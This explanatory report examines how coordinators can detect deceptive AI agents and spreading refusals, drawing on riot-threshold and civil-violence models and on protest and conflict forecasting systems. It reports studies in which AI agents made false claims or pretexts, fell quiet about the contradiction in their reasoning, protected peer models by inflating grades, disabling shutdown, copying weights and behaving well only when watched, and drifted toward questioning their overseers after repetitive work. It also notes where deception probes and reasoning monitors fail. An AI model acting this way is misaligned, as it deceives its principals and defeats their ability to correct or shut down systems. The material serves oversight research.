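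The judge didn't check whether the doubts were correct, so these figures don't show how good the agents were at detecting deception. About half of the 187 doubts concerned misstatements of what someone had said or agreed earlier. Only 32 concerned a pretext or a selective account, even though substitute reasons were more common than false claims under the same strict instructions. The agents seem to have noticed contradictions more readily than true statements that hid the real reason.

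An observer can also test an excuse by removing the obstacle, as the person who promised to catch Briggs and Scheutz's robot did. In another version of *Trilemma*, a colleague named George asked Alice for help at 4 p.m., the only time Bob was free to meet. When Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent asked George to reschedule or declined his 4 p.m. slot in 58 of 62 runs. When she did object, it explicitly cited the 4 p.m. commitment as a reason for refusing the task with Bob in 28 of 70 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was especially likely to do this. When Bob offered a later time, it dropped the scheduling argument but kept refusing.

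If an agent blames an obstacle for its refusal but still refuses once the obstacle is gone, the obstacle wasn't the whole reason. This doesn't show what the real reason is, and the agent may not have lied, since it could have had two reasons and mentioned only one.

### Cross-checks between observers

Observers who compare what they have seen can catch a lie that none could catch alone. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with 21 language models in 8,718 games based on *Among Us*. In this game, "crewmates" do tasks around a map while one or two "impostors" secretly kill them. At meetings, the players compare accounts of where everyone was and vote on whom to eject.

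Before and after each discussion, every agent gave the probability that each other player was an impostor. Mirakhor scored the crewmates by subtracting their average squared error from 1, so a perfect detector would score 1. The table shows the scores in games where all players used the same model. The last column is the score a crewmate would get by giving every other player the same probability, based only on the starting numbers of players and impostors.

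| Players | Impostors | Average score | Score without any detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.776 | 0.778 |

Mirakhor concludes that the models have solved detection but not deception. The table only partly supports this. The crewmates did better than a blind guess when there was one impostor, but only about as well as a blind guess when there were two. This comparison is rough because the blind-guess baseline changes as players die. Mirakhor attributes the crewmates' lower win rate with two impostors to the impostors covering for each other.

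The crewmates also had unusual help, because the simulator checked claims about locations against its own records and alerted the listeners when it found a lie. This makes it less surprising that, for all 21 models, discussions on average made the crewmates more suspicious of the impostors. In a workplace without such records, a lie about where someone was could easily go unnoticed.

The agents' probabilities were also well calibrated in games between different models, meaning that when they gave a 70% chance, they were right about 70% of the time. But an observer that gave every player the same correct base rate would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell an impostor from a crewmate.

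Cross-checking also fails when observers copy each other's mistakes. In the AI Village, technical problems made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and the other agents became wary of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 then claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. All the other agents went along with this and voted GPT-5 out, though it was never a saboteur. Their agreement added almost no evidence, much like the agreement between identical models that made the same errors in Beaumaster and Schrater's tests.

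A group can also miss a motive that none of its members thinks of. In 32 runs of the main *Trilemma* experiment, another agent clearly revealed that someone was avoiding Bob, and Bob's agent explicitly considered this possibility in 29 of them. It did so in only eight of the other 38 runs, and never came to believe it in any of those 38. Alice's and Carol's agents guessed this motive much more easily. In 62 of the 82 runs with stricter confidentiality, at least one of them wondered whether the other employee also wanted to avoid Bob, usually because its own employee did. An observer that shares a rebel's grievance may therefore be better at recognising the rebellion, but it may also wrongly attribute that grievance to other agents.

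### Reasoning and internal activations

An observer that runs the other agent's model, or has access to it, can look for evidence that the agent never meant to share. The easiest evidence to read is the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. In *Trilemma*, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims had admitted in their reasoning that the claim was false. A monitor that searched only for admissions would have missed the other 21, which had read the contradicting fact earlier in the run but never mentioned the contradiction.

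In a test with 100 agents, an instruction never to lie barely reduced the number that made false claims, from 30 to 28. The number that did so without admitting it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues call this a small effect. If it is real, the instruction made the deception harder to detect.

A monitor can also look at a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between the layers of its neural network as it processes text. The usual tool is a *linear probe*. To build one, researchers collect examples in which they know whether the model is being honest or deceptive, and record its activations $x$ for each. They then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

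$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. When the model later writes something new, they calculate $s$ from its activations and raise an alarm if the score is above a threshold.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on simple examples to detect deception in Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them in more realistic situations, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. The AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still did not consider this good enough for a robust defence.

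Probes need access to the model's internals, which a coordinator won't have if the worker runs on another company's model. A probe may also react to the topic of deception, and so flag an honest agent that is investigating someone else's lie. If its training examples of deception are all false statements, it may miss an agent that misleads with true ones or resists by working slowly.

A probe that looks for signs of knowing deception may also find few if the agent has persuaded itself that its claim is true before sending the message. In *Trilemma*, 18 of the 20 agents that admitted a claim was false argued the doubt away in their reasoning before making the claim, and 12 of those 18 ended up treating it as true. Taraz and colleagues plan to release the full transcripts, including this reasoning, so that others can test monitors on them.

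## Recognising when separate refusals become a collective revolt

Suppose a coordinator manages 100 workers, and each has a 1% chance of refusing an order each day. If the workers decide independently, the coordinator should expect about one refusal a day and can ignore the possibility that all 100 will refuse at once. But if the workers watch each other, one refusal can set off a second, and those two can set off a third. The coordinator could then badly underestimate the chance of a mass refusal, even if it correctly predicts how each worker behaves on its own.

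### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how this can happen. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of other people who must join in before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. A riot, for example, becomes safer to join as it grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

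In Granovetter's example, 100 people are standing in a square. One has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

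The second crowd is also less stable than it looks. If anyone else joined by accident, there would be two rioters, both people with threshold 2 could follow, and everyone else would join after them. An observer who saw one broken window and 99 calm people could not know this.

In general, let $F(x)$ be the share of the crowd with thresholds of $x$ or lower, and $r(t)$ the share rioting at step $t$. Then

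$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

If 60% of people are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or lower will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$, where $r$ is the share of people rioting and $F(r)$ is the share whose threshold is $r$ or lower.

Knowing the average threshold is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2 and the average stays the same, the final number of rioters climbs slowly to around six. Just above that point, it jumps to nearly 100.

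Friendships can change the outcome too. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting, and a bystander in the crowd has a threshold of 50%. She has 20 friends there, 15 of whom are rioting. If each friend counts twice as much as a stranger, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. In simulations with friendships, the first crowd, where everyone had rioted, most often ended up with a single rioter. The second crowd rarely had more than five to ten rioters.

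Chance affects who is present. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, 37% of them will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% will have one person who starts and nobody willing to be second. Just over half of the crowds will therefore have at most one rioter, although they all come from the same population. Likewise, if a coordinator assigned two teams of workers at random from the same pool, it shouldn't conclude that a quiet team is more loyal than a rebellious one.

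A person's threshold is hard to measure before they act, and it can change from one riot to the next because it depends on the situation. An observer can estimate thresholds afterwards from the order in which people joined, then look for traits that predict them. Granovetter describes a test of this by David Dozier, who used data on when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier fitted his equations to 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. The threshold model predicted far better than ordinary statistical methods when women's traits explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Granovetter warned that some of those traits could only have been measured after the period began.

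Even someone who knows a person's exact threshold knows little about what that person wants. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think it was right to break the law or particularly want to. They joined in because they would have lost status by holding back. Similarly, a worker that joins a refusal may not share the objection that started it.

### Discontent that people hide

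Granovetter's crowd responds to the rioters it can see. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why visible opposition may be smaller than real opposition. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Their silence makes the government look secure, and this gives others a reason to stay silent too. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then persuade a few people to speak up. This makes it look larger still, and the government's support may collapse.

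In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran pointed out that weeks before Russia's February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would not live to see the great revolution. Lenin had every reason to look for signs of revolt, but he couldn't see what people were keeping to themselves.

A coordinator that sees only public behaviour can't tell whether 100 obedient workers are all content or 99 of them are waiting for someone else to refuse first. Asking each worker privately might help, but only if the workers believe an honest answer won't be used against them.

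Records made after a revolt can also mislead. *Now out of never*, a post on the blog *Utopia, You Are Standing In It* that summarises Kuran's later article on the Eastern European revolutions of 1989, notes that once people have joined a growing movement, they present themselves as long-standing members of the opposition. A detector trained on their accounts might learn to look for early signs that were never there.

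Committed rebels may also try to make discontent look more common than it is. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to change what the public believes about the level of anti-government feeling. The model has two possible outcomes, one in which a revolution may happen and one in which it certainly won't. What people expect of each other determines which outcome occurs, so an observer that knew only the country's economic and political conditions might not be able to tell which to expect.

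### Epstein's model of civil violence

Epstein (2002), in *Modeling civil violence*, turned ideas like these into a simulation in which each person decides whether to rebel. The people and a number of police officers move at random around a grid. Each person can see only nearby squares and feels a grievance against the government:

$$G = H(1 - L)$$

$H$ is the hardship the person feels and $L$ is how legitimate the person considers the government, both from 0 to 1. Hardship causes no grievance if the person considers the government completely legitimate. Epstein's example is the bombing of London in the Second World War, which caused great suffering but didn't turn people against the British government.

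The person then estimates the chance of being arrested:

$$P = 1 - e^{-k\,C/A}$$

$C$ is the number of police officers the person can see, and $A$ is the number of active rebels, including the person making the decision. Epstein set $k$ to 2.3, so that a lone rebel facing one officer expects a 90% chance of arrest. The person rebels if

$$G - R \times P > T$$

where $R$ is the person's aversion to risk and $T$ is a small threshold, which Epstein set to 0.1.

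A person with a hardship of 0.8 who rates the government's legitimacy at 0.5 has a grievance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The table shows what this person would do in different situations, given a risk aversion of 0.5.

| Officers in view | Active rebels, including this person | Estimated chance of arrest | Grievance minus risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | −0.05 | Stay quiet |
| 1 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.06 | Stay quiet |
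| 1 | 3 | 0.54 | 0.13 | Rebel |
| 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.18 | Rebel |
| 2 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.06 | Stay quiet |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | Rebel |

The person's grievance is the same in every row. In Granovetter's terms, this person's threshold is two other rebels when one officer is nearby, and it changes when officers arrive or leave.

Epstein was surprised to find that people with a grievance acted like loyal citizens when the police were near and rebelled once the police moved away. An observer that is also the authority may therefore see obedience wherever it looks. Epstein found this behaviour by watching individuals on the screen, and added that a graph of the total number of rebels would not have revealed it.

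Rebellions in the simulation came in bursts. Epstein counted an outburst whenever more than 50 people were rebelling at once. Over 100,000 rounds, the average gap between outbursts was 60 rounds, with a standard deviation of 55. Outbursts began when rebels happened to gather in an area with few police, which made it safe enough for people with milder grievances to join. Epstein compares this to Petrograd on the day before the uprising of 1917, when food queues, 20,000 locked-out workers, off-duty soldiers and a Women's Day march all happened to be in the streets at once.

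Epstein also tried out a possible warning sign, a "ripeness" index. It multiplies the average grievance by the share of people who are quiet, then divides by the average risk aversion. The index is high when many people stay quiet even though they have serious grievances and aren't especially cautious. In the run he plotted, it rose before each outburst.

### What an observer would have to know

Epstein could calculate the index because his program contained everyone's grievance. A real observer would have to estimate each person's hardship, view of the government and aversion to risk, as well as how many rebels and officers that person could see. Of these, the observer can directly observe only the numbers of rebels and officers, and only if it knows where each person is looking.

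Small mistakes in these estimates can change the prediction. With one officer and two active rebels, the person in the table stays quiet. If the observer estimated this person's hardship at 0.9 instead of 0.8, it would calculate 0.11 and predict rebellion. It would also wrongly predict rebellion if it estimated the person's risk aversion at 0.4.

Epstein wanted to know whether a few simple rules could produce patterns that look like real unrest, and he did not claim to have measured any of these quantities. The results depend on the exact rules. The NetLogo Models Library's *Rebellion*, a public version of the simulation, rounds the ratio of police to rebels down to a whole number, and according to its documentation, the bursts disappear without this change. With rounding, one officer and two rebels give a ratio of 0, so the person in the table sees no risk and rebels, whereas under the published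 formula the same person stays quiet.

Other researchers have compared versions of the model with real data, but these comparisons don't show that it can detect an approaching revolt. According to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence*, one extension was validated against crime data from 5,660 US cities. Crime is a poor substitute for rebellion, since most criminals aren't trying to change who is in charge. *Understanding the Dynamics of Violent Political Revolutions in an Agent-Based Framework* (2016) cites a related model by Dan Braha that reproduced the distribution of real episodes of unrest. A model can match how often unrest of each size occurs without being able to predict where or when the next episode will be.

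Later versions also change the rule for joining. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* (2022) multiplies a person's grievance by peer pressure, because research on protest has found that social ties affect who takes part. Weimer (2012), in *Forecasting Effects of Influence Operations*, a US Air Force thesis, lets people form friendships based on shared beliefs and persuade each other. Weimer used an invented population to compare propaganda strategies and did not try to predict how any particular society would respond. (Forecasting from records of real protests is a separate field with its own methods.)

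Some of this would be easier for a coordinator of AI workers. It may have a record of every message the workers exchanged, so it could know which of the others' refusals each had seen. It would be harder to establish whether AI agents have anything like a grievance or a threshold.

### AI models that protect other models

One way AI agents could resist collectively is by protecting each other from people. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had a routine task that affected whether another model, its "peer", would be shut down. The instructions didn't ask the model to protect its peer. The model only learned how well the two had worked together before, from a source such as a file or a stored memory.

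In one scenario, the model graded a financial report for a peer whose results deserved a C, the grade that would trigger a shutdown. In another, it could edit a settings file that controlled whether shutdowns happened. In a third, it was told to move files off a server that was about to close, but only those updated since the start of 2025. The peer's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, dated from 2024, so following the instructions meant losing them.

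All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They inflated scores, disabled the shutdown, copied the weights to another server, or behaved properly only when they thought people were monitoring them. They did so more often when the peer had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but sometimes protected uncooperative peers too. The Claude models also sometimes refused the task openly, saying that shutting down the peer would be unethical.

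*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication with five of the models, confirmed that they protected cooperative peers more in most scenarios, but it did not confirm the size of the difference. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some for Gemini 3 Flash were off by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, their results also differed from their published ones. Google might have caused this by changing the model, but outsiders can't check.

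The replication also tested whether the models were loyal to other AI systems in particular, by replacing the peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between how much they protected the human and the AI. Solidarity among machines is therefore an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would fit better, though the replication did not identify the cause.

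Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) gives two other possible explanations. Models may have absorbed human patterns of loyalty from their training text, or their safety training may apply too broadly, leading them to treat deleting a working AI system as harm. Neither explanation requires the model to feel friendship or have a grievance. However, Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting peers, so the models weren't just following a hint in their instructions.

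The models' written reasoning shows that at least some of this was not accidental. In the replication, when Kimi K2.5 acted against its instructions, its reasoning acknowledged the conflict and gave a justification in 99% of cases. But a stated justification isn't necessarily the cause of the behaviour. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 do so less often.

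The replication tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its training. The rates for the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to a similar total at each stage (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points). A detector that checked only for copied weights would have reported a large improvement between the first stage and the last, because that rate fell from 9.1 to 2.8. Over the same period, the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0.

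These experiments don't show a collective revolt, because only one model acted in each test and the peer did nothing. To find a threshold, researchers would have to vary how many other agents were already resisting and see whether the model became more likely to join them. The experiments do show a risk in relying on AI agents to report on each other, because the agent writing the report may be protecting the one it describes.

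### What agents say after repetitive work

In Epstein's model, hardship and lost legitimacy produce grievance. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026) tested for a similar effect in AI agents, using 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent was "Worker C" on a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. Half had their work accepted quickly with clear feedback. The others had to revise adequate work five or six times, and the manager told them only that it still didn't fully meet the requirements.

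The researchers also varied how the workers were paid, whether the manager was respectful or curt, and whether poor performers might be "shut down and replaced". Afterwards the agents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with political statements.

Agents that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. The average shift was small, about 2% to 5% of the scale. For Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. Sonnet also became more supportive of labour unions and redistribution, but the other two models did not. Pay and the manager's manner made no big difference, which is surprising if the agents were reacting to unfairness as people do.

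A smaller follow-up of 320 sessions tested whether these attitudes could spread. Agents wrote a note for a future copy of themselves, and new agents read the notes before doing the easy version of the work. The new agents that read notes from overworked agents also became more critical on average. The notes rarely mentioned politics, so an observer searching for political language would have missed most of them.

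Imas, Hall and Nguyen don't claim that the agents have real political beliefs. They accept that an agent may be playing a role, because the text it learned from is full of complaints about jobs like this one. Some of the agents' writing also showed that they suspected a test. A reader of the post objected that the model recognises the story of a frustrated worker with a bad manager and continues it, so the change was not a drift in preferences at all. The reader still thought the notes mattered, because text that agents pass to each other without human review can affect later behaviour whether or not the attitudes in it are real.

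A larger gap is that the experiment measured what agents said, not whether they refused anything. Imas, Hall and Nguyen suggest that agents with these attitudes may be more likely to shirk or sabotage their work, but they left testing this to later research. In Epstein's terms, they found a possible change in legitimacy but did not show that it affects the decision to rebel.

### Telling a spreading revolt from a shared cause

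AI agents can act together in large numbers. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt's summary of it.

However, many agents can do the same thing without influencing each other. Granovetter discusses an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street open their umbrellas at the same moment because each is responding to the rain. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to behave like this, as the copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did when they misread the same Hanabi players without communicating.

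The coordinator could test whether refusals are spreading by controlling which workers hear about them. Suppose it tells 50 workers about every refusal and tells another 50 nothing. If 30 in each group refuse to enter aisle 7, they probably have a common reason, and the coordinator should check the aisle. If 30 of the informed workers refuse and only five of the others do, the refusals are probably spreading. One drawback is that news of the refusals may push some workers past their thresholds. The test also doesn't show whether the workers are right to refuse. Refusals may be spreading because the first worker saw a real hazard and the others believed it.

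## Forecasting unrest in human populations

Forecasters of real unrest work from newspapers, social media and records of past violence, because they can't look up people's grievances as Epstein could in his simulation. Their systems are still probably the most thoroughly tested way to detect human revolt, because outsiders can compare each forecast with what happened.

A forecaster may want to know whether existing unrest will continue, whether unrest will begin somewhere calm, or whether a particular person will take part. The evidence that forecasting works is good for existing unrest, weak for new unrest and missing for individual participation.

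### Dated alerts from news and social media

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that began forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, funded it. EMBERS emailed about 40 alerts a day. Each alert gave the date and city of an expected protest, the reason for it, the section of the population involved and a probability.

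Five separate models produced the alerts:

- The planned protest model searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. It ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
- The volume model counted protest-related words in tweets and news. It combined these counts with exchange rates, databases of political events and the number of people using Tor, a network that hides a user's location.
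- The query expansion model began with a few words such as "protest" and "march", looked for other words that stood out in the same tweets, and repeated the search with those. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which nobody would have put on a list of keywords.
- The cascade model followed a topic as it spread from Twitter users to their followers, and used the size and duration of the spread to estimate the chance of a protest the next day.
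- The baseline model assumed that combinations of place, cause, group and weekday that had been common in the past three months would come up again.

The system then merged duplicate alerts, filled in missing details from past protests and dropped alerts that it expected to be poor.

To score EMBERS, analysts at an independent organisation, MITRE, compiled a monthly list of protests from newspapers. An alert could match a protest in the same country if the predicted and actual dates were at most seven days apart and EMBERS had sent the alert before the day a newspaper reported the protest. A possible match earned up to one point each for date, place, type of protest and population group. Suppose EMBERS predicted a peaceful wage protest by teachers, and it took place in the right city but two days late, and turned violent. The alert would get 0.71 for the date, 1 for the place, 0.67 for the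 type and 1 for the group, for a total of 3.38 out of 4. A matching program then paired alerts with protests, using each alert and each protest only once, to make the total score as high as possible.

*Precision* is the share of alerts that matched a protest, and *recall* is the share of protests that matched an alert. The table combines one month's results from the 2014 paper with later results from *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016).

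| | Precision | Recall | Average lead time | Quality out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, from the 2014 paper | 0.69 | 0.82 | 8.9 days | 3.11 |
| Month 12 of the programme | 0.59 | 0.80 | 3.9 days | 2.57 |
| Month 24 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 7.5 days | 3.10 |
| Month 36 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 9.8 days | 3.40 |

These figures overstate how well EMBERS performed. Lead time is counted from the alert to the newspaper report of a protest, not to the protest itself. If EMBERS sent an alert on 3 June about a protest that took place on 5 June and newspapers reported it on 7 June, the lead time was four days, but anyone planning around the protest had only two. The matching rule was also generous, because in a country with protests every week, an alert for almost any date will fall within seven days of one.

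A comparison with a simple forecast is more informative. EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher for quality than a model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the past three months. When alerts also had to be within 300 km of the protest, its lead grew to about 1 point. But in ordinary months the simple model did about as well. Among the five models, the baseline scored 3.0 for quality by itself, and none of the others scored higher. (Quality counts only matched alerts, so a model can score well while missing most protests.)

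### Deaths from armed conflict, month by month

The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, forecasts how many people will die in armed conflict. It makes one forecast per month for each country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for each square of a grid. The squares are about 55 km across near the equator.

According to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, the inputs to VIEWS include past violence, social and economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. VIEWS combines the forecasts of several models in an *ensemble*.

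Its main target is the number of deaths in conflicts that involve a government. A bloodless uprising would therefore count as zero, while all deaths in a war between two states, such as the one in Ukraine, are included.

Hegre, Vesco and colleagues invited other researchers to compete at this task, and thirteen teams took part (*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, 2025). Each team had to give probabilities for different numbers of deaths, because very different risks can have the same average. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2, but an aid agency would prepare for them differently.

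The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^\infty \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability of $x$ deaths or fewer, and $y$ is the actual number. The term $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 100 deaths. The score is 0.1² × 100 = 1 if nobody dies and 0.9² × 100 = 81 if 100 people do. A second forecaster gives each outcome a 50% chance and scores 25 either way. About 87% of country-months have no deaths. If 100 people died in each of the others, the first forecaster would average 11.4 and beat the second's 25, despite scoring far worse in the months with deaths.

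### How far the models beat a repeat of the past

Hegre and colleagues also scored some very simple forecasts for 2018 to 2023. The forecasts for each calendar year could use data only up to the previous October. The table gives three of the results for countries.

| Forecast | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | Average, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 23.0 | 121.0 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Same as the last known month | 9.5 | 131.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
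| Any of the last 12 known months, equally likely | 9.2 | 124.0 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

In 2019, repeating the deaths of the past 12 months as the forecast cut the error by 60% compared with predicting no deaths. In 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the same method did slightly worse than predicting no deaths. Repeating a single month can produce forecasts that are far too high. The forecasts for 2023 used the deaths of October 2022 for every month of the year, but the average number of deaths fell by more than half between 2022 and 2023.

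The 12-month forecast can never predict an outbreak, because it gives a 100% chance of no deaths in any country that has had none for a year. Yet in February 2025, when the teams were competing on months that nobody had seen in advance, PRIO reported that this forecast was leading the rankings for both countries and grid squares. The standings were interim, since the competition ran until June, and they don't show how VIEWS's own ensemble compared.

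Some entries did beat such benchmarks when tested on past years. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, built models that first estimate whether anyone will die in a grid square and then how many. These models beat the simple forecasts on nearly every measure from 2018 to 2023, but by tiny margins. Because over 99% of grid squares have no deaths in a given month, even a useful improvement barely changes the average score. The models were clearly better in countries with some violence that year. In February 2025, they scored slightly worse than the 12-month forecast for grid squares.

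Other results also suggest that past violence is the most useful input. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a model that uses only the locations and dates of past violence, and reports that the model beat the 2020 version of VIEWS on the main measure for all three types of violence tested. That version is several years old, so the result doesn't show that political and economic data are useless.

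A model that relies on past violence can forecast it in too many places. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, where the VIEWS forecast closely matched the previous year's map of deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths each in 19 grid squares, but only seven squares had that many. The paper's own model predicted eight such squares. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate a rival method.

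ReliefWeb notes that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Judging that record requires knowing how many the previous year's list would have gotten right. Wars often last for years, so it could be most of them.

### Why onset is harder

In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths. Most models did worse than a forecast of no change, and even sophisticated ones tended to miss outbreaks in places that had been peaceful.

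Forecasters are much better at saying where conflict is likely than when it will erupt. Mittermaier and colleagues explain part of the reason. Poverty, terrain and political institutions can show that a country is at risk, but they change too slowly to show which month violence will start. Levels of past violence change quickly enough to be useful, but a peaceful place has no past violence to measure.

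EMBERS had the same difficulty forecasting protests. In June 2013, a rise in bus fares set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the start, then correctly forecast the surge and the spread to other cities. About 68% of its alerts in this period came from the planned protest model, which could use the public announcements that organisers were making by then to forecast upcoming protests.

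Muthiah and colleagues distinguish events by whether their cause and timing are known in advance:

| | Timing known | Timing unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause known** | Planned events, such as a union march | Spontaneous events, such as the 2013 protests in Brazil |
| **Cause unknown** | Recurring events, such as weekly vigils | Rare shocks, such as the sudden rise of Islamic State |

EMBERS could forecast planned and recurring events well. To forecast spontaneous ones, it would have had to predict which of many fare rises or police videos would start a mass protest. Threshold models suggest why this is hard. In these models, two nearly identical crowds can react very differently to the same event.

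Forecasting systems can miss even planned protests for mundane reasons. In 2015 EMBERS forecast too few protests in Brazil because its developers had translated its Spanish rules for recognising dates into Portuguese, and the translated rules missed many dates. In Mexico the system failed to recognise the hashtag "#1Dmx" as 1 December. It predicted a nationwide protest for that day, but not its size or the cities involved.

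Neither EMBERS nor VIEWS predicts whether a particular person will rebel. EMBERS named broad groups, such as workers or people in education, and PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report on a project to extend VIEWS, says that the project handles no personal information. The accuracy of their forecasts doesn't apply to individuals. Someone who knows that 20,000 of a city's million residents will join a protest can still give a randomly chosen resident only a 2% chance of joining.

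### Asking language models

*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tests whether language models can forecast violence from what they learned in training. The models predicted whether a conflict would escalate, ease, stay stable or give way to peace, and estimated the number of deaths. In one setting they relied only on their training, and in another they also received retrieved information. The test covered several regions, including the Horn of Africa and the Middle East, from 2020 to 2024.

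Tests on past years can overstate a language model's forecasting skill. If the model's training text describes the war in Ethiopia, a correct "forecast" of that war may only repeat that text. EMBERS avoided this problem by sending its alerts in advance. Even a model trained only on text up to the forecast date would have more information about heavily reported wars than about obscure ones. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) examines such gaps in models' knowledge of conflict zones. A fair comparison would score language models, VIEWS and the 12-month repeat in the same way on forecasts of future months.

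### Unreported protests and warnings that people act on

Most records of conflict come from the news. Mittermaier and colleagues note that the reported details, including the place and number of deaths, are reasonably accurate. It is much harder to know how many events go unreported. Editors choose what they find newsworthy, some outlets take sides, and information from remote areas may never reach a reporter. Governments may also misreport the economic and political data that forecasters use.

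Only about 5% of tweets carried an exact location when Ramakrishnan and colleagues built EMBERS, and those came disproportionately from wealthier people with smartphones. The system therefore also used profiles and place names in the text to locate tweets. Social media was still useful, since recall fell by a third without it, but lead time fell by more than half when EMBERS used social media alone.

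Missing reports are especially harmful when the same kind of source is used both to make forecasts and to score them. If a government stopped newspapers from covering protests in one province, EMBERS would have less evidence of unrest there, and MITRE's list would include fewer of the protests that EMBERS missed. A correct alert about an unlisted protest would count as a false alarm. The system could therefore score well while learning, wrongly, that the censored province was calm.

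Forecasts can also change what happens. Muthiah and colleagues point out that if a government responds to a grievance in time, organisers may call off the protest. An alert that prompted the response would then look wrong. A government could also use the alert to suppress the protest. A public forecast might instead make a protest more likely by convincing hesitant people that enough others would turn up. A forecaster would need to record who received each alert and what they did about it before counting an unfulfilled alert as a mistake.

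### What a planning agent could do with a forecast

An agent that plans deliveries could use EMBERS-style alerts to route trucks around a city centre on the day of a march, or to move staff out the evening before. VIEWS is too coarse for that, but it could help an aid agency decide which region should get extra food supplies in the coming months. For both uses, it is enough to know where trouble is likely, without knowing who will cause it or whether they are right.

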